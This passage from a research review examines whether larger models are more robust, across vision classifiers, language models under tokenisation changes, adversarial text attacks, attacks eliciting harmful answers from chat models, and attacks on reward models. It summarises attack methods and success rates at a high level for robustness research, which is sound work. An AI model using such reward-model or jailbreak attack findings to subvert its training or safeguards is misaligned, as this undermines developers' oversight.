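On MLQA, the relative loss fell only because the larger models had higher scores to begin with. All three lost about 7 points. MGSM is better evidence for size, since the normal scores were almost equal and the largest model still lost 2 points less than the smallest. On two multiple-choice tests, the 8B and 14B models also had similar normal scores, and the larger one lost about a point less. (The 4B model often failed to follow the instructions on those tests, so its results there mean little.)

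Differences between families were larger. Averaged over six tests, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8 per cent of its score and Qwen3-8B lost 11.4 per cent, although the two are about the same size. The families differ in design, tokeniser, training data and fine-tuning, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on many different splits of the same English questions and describe this as an effective remedy. The best version raised accuracy on random splits from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent, but it also raised accuracy on normal tokens from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent. The relative loss hardly changed (8.5 per cent before and 8.6 after), so the training made the model more accurate but no less sensitive to the split.

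Ghosh and Jyothi report scores averaged over five random seeds. They don't report how often the answer to a question changed from one split to another, so none of these figures measures stability.

### Image classifiers

The steepest reported trend with size comes from vision. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers on six kinds of altered image, including random colour shifts, partial masks and artistic renderings. Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that the model gets wrong after the change. For a model with $N$ parameters, they found

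$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

Each tenfold increase in parameters is associated with an attack success rate about 13.4 percentage points lower. If extended, this trend would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so it must flatten before then. The largest model tested had 2.9 billion parameters.

Larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in size still had an effect of 12.5 points, compared with only 0.5 for data. The fit did not account for other differences between the models, which included convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer. The models also differed in image resolution and training objective, and some developers had selected their training images much more carefully than others.

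These differences can have large effects in individual models. For Swinv2-L, which has 198 million parameters, the line predicts an attack success rate of 30 per cent. Its actual rate was 16.8 per cent, about what the line predicts for a model ten times as large. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest rate, at 10.3 per cent against a predicted 20. SigLIP models of similar size did not quite match it, despite training on over 150 times as many images.

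The four DINOv2 models, which range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, used the same dataset, and the larger ones were more robust. This comparison is better evidence that size affects robustness than the line fitted to all 36 models.

Training could also change robustness without changing a model's size. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, an older convolutional network, on images partly covered by geometric masks. The fine-tuned network came close to human accuracy on masked images, whereas the ordinary ResNet50 failed even when the masks were faint. The improvement carried over to masks of other shapes but not other colours.

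### A theorem about capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, give a mathematical argument that larger models tolerate a greater shift between the tasks they were trained on and the tasks they meet. It concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each task in the theorem is to predict a number from $d$ inputs, and the prompt contains $k$ examples. If the tasks shift by a distance $\rho$ in the worst possible direction, then

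$$\text{worst-case loss} \le \text{ordinary loss} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{k}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where $m$ is the head dimension, the length of the lists of numbers that each attention head compares. While the term with $m$ dominates, the largest shift that keeps the extra loss below a given limit grows as $\sqrt{m}$. Four times the head dimension allows twice the shift. The term with $\rho^2$ does not depend on $m$, however, so the guarantee levels off however large $m$ becomes.

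The proof covers a single layer of simplified, linear attention with no feed-forward sublayer. Earlier work had shown that a trained model of this kind performs ridge regression (a standard way to fit a line without overfitting) on the examples in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on sensitivity from the ridge formula, but neither the formula nor the limit contains the head dimension $m$. They introduce $m$ through a further assumption about how sensitivity falls in models with several heads, so the theorem partly assumes the benefit of capacity it is meant to explain.

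Head dimension also need not grow in proportion to parameter count. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 released language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, and the models' head dimensions ranged only from 64 to 128. By the square-root rule, that difference allows a shift at most 41 per cent greater. If the theorem holds for real transformers, it concerns head dimension, which is a design choice, at least as much as model size.

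To test these models, the researchers gave some of the examples in the prompt the wrong label and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70 per cent. With eight examples, this share was 0.44 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.51 for the 1.5B version and 0.59 for the 3B version. With four examples, it was 0.60 for the 3B model and 0.57 for the 7B one. That difference is about an eighth of one label, so the two models were practically tied, and more than doubling the size brought no visible gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3B model's slight lead to depth, because it has 36 layers and the 7B model has 28. But a Cerebras model with 1.3 billion parameters had a lower share than a shallower one with 590 million (0.20 against 0.30).

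The safe share is difficult to interpret for another reason. When more than half of the labels are wrong in a task with two possible answers, a model that learned from the examples would mostly answer wrongly. If the 3B and 7B models stayed above 70 per cent accuracy at such levels, they must have relied on what they already knew. (The paper also describes changing at most half of the labels, which leaves values above 0.5 unexplained.)

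The fixed threshold also favours accurate models. If two models both lose 4 points of accuracy for every 10 per cent of wrong labels, one that starts at 90 per cent accuracy stays above the threshold until half of the labels are wrong, while one that starts at 78 per cent stays above it only until a fifth are wrong. Across the 21 models, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.90 with the safe share. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that size adds robustness beyond what accuracy predicts.

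### Deliberate attacks

The images in the vision study were altered without targeting a particular model, whereas a deliberate attacker keeps searching until a change works. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first posted in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran such searches against Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models to classify texts and counted only attacks on texts that each model had classified correctly.

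Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Ordinary accuracy did not predict these results either, since even the smallest Pythia model was about 98 per cent accurate on spam detection. In Qwen2.5, size helped on some tasks and not on others.

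The trend became clearer after adversarial training, in which a model trains further on examples that have fooled it. When this training used only 0.001 per cent as much computation as pretraining, larger models were harder to attack in both families. They also needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round required more computation. Large models kept any lead they had at the start but did not extend it. When Howe and colleagues tried an attack slightly different from the one used in training, the larger models kept more of their protection. A very different attack defeated models of every size.

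Qwen2.5's chat versions show a similar pattern without extra training by the researchers. Their resistance to attacks meant to elicit harmful answers rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because the developer had already given these versions safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

Dense retrieval gives a cleaner comparison, because Liu and colleagues tested BERT models of the same architecture and sizes with and without adversarial training. Without adversarial training, robustness to attack improved with size overall but fluctuated too much to fit a scaling law. With it, a power law in parameter count explained 91 per cent of the variance, so whether there was a usable law depended on the training recipe. The law covers only a narrow range of sizes, though. Liu and colleagues estimate that improving both robustness and ordinary performance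 by 10 per cent over the best current model would take 175 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as their largest model had.

Without adversarial training, larger reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, are not consistently more robust. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked the 1B, 3B and 8B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. The 3B version was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often as the models grew. All three learned from the same 26 million comparisons between answers, but the 8B version was built on Llama 3.1 and the smaller two on Llama 3.2. The result is a counterexample to a steady benefit from size, but three models built on two generations of Llama cannot establish the trend.

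In the same study, Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3B reward models and found that combining adversarial training methods reduced the success rate of attacks using simple text edits from 93 to 63 per cent. Protection against one type of attack often did not extend to another. A model's apparent robustness also depended on how long the attacker searched, since adversarial training seemed to help a retrieval model much more when the search was short.

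An attack that defeats every model, or none, can't show whether robustness changes with model size. The result can also depend on how one measures the attacker's effort. Larger Pythia models took more steps to attack, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps. But each step requires more computation on a larger model, so larger models always took more computation to attack.

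### What carries over to random inference

A model can be easy to attack and still be very stable under random disturbances. Suppose one in 10,000 possible disturbances changes one model's answer, and one in a million changes a second model's answer. Each model would almost certainly keep its answer through 100 random trials. An attacker who tried 50,000 random disturbances would have a 99 per cent chance of changing the first model's answer and a 5 per cent chance of changing the second's.

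Attackers do more damage than random noise because they can choose the direction of the change. If a model's score is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, the worst change of a given length moves the score about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as a typical random change of the same length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is nearly 400. Poor results under attack are therefore weak evidence of how stable a model is under random noise.

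A model that performs well under attack also has some resistance to random changes of the same kind and strength. But these results, like the universal law of robustness, concern changes to the input, so they do not guarantee stability under dropout.

The most plausible link between robustness to altered inputs and stability under random inference is the margin between a model's top two answers. If larger models resist altered inputs because their margins are wider, random inference should often change fewer of their answers too. But there is no reason to expect this stability from a model that has only learned to ignore one kind of change. The ResNet50 that handled masks until their colours changed seems to be such a model.

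One could test the link in adversarially trained models of several sizes from one family by measuring how often attacks succeed and what share of answers change between random passes. Comparing these models with versions that had no adversarial training would show whether the training makes answers more stable or only protects against the attack.
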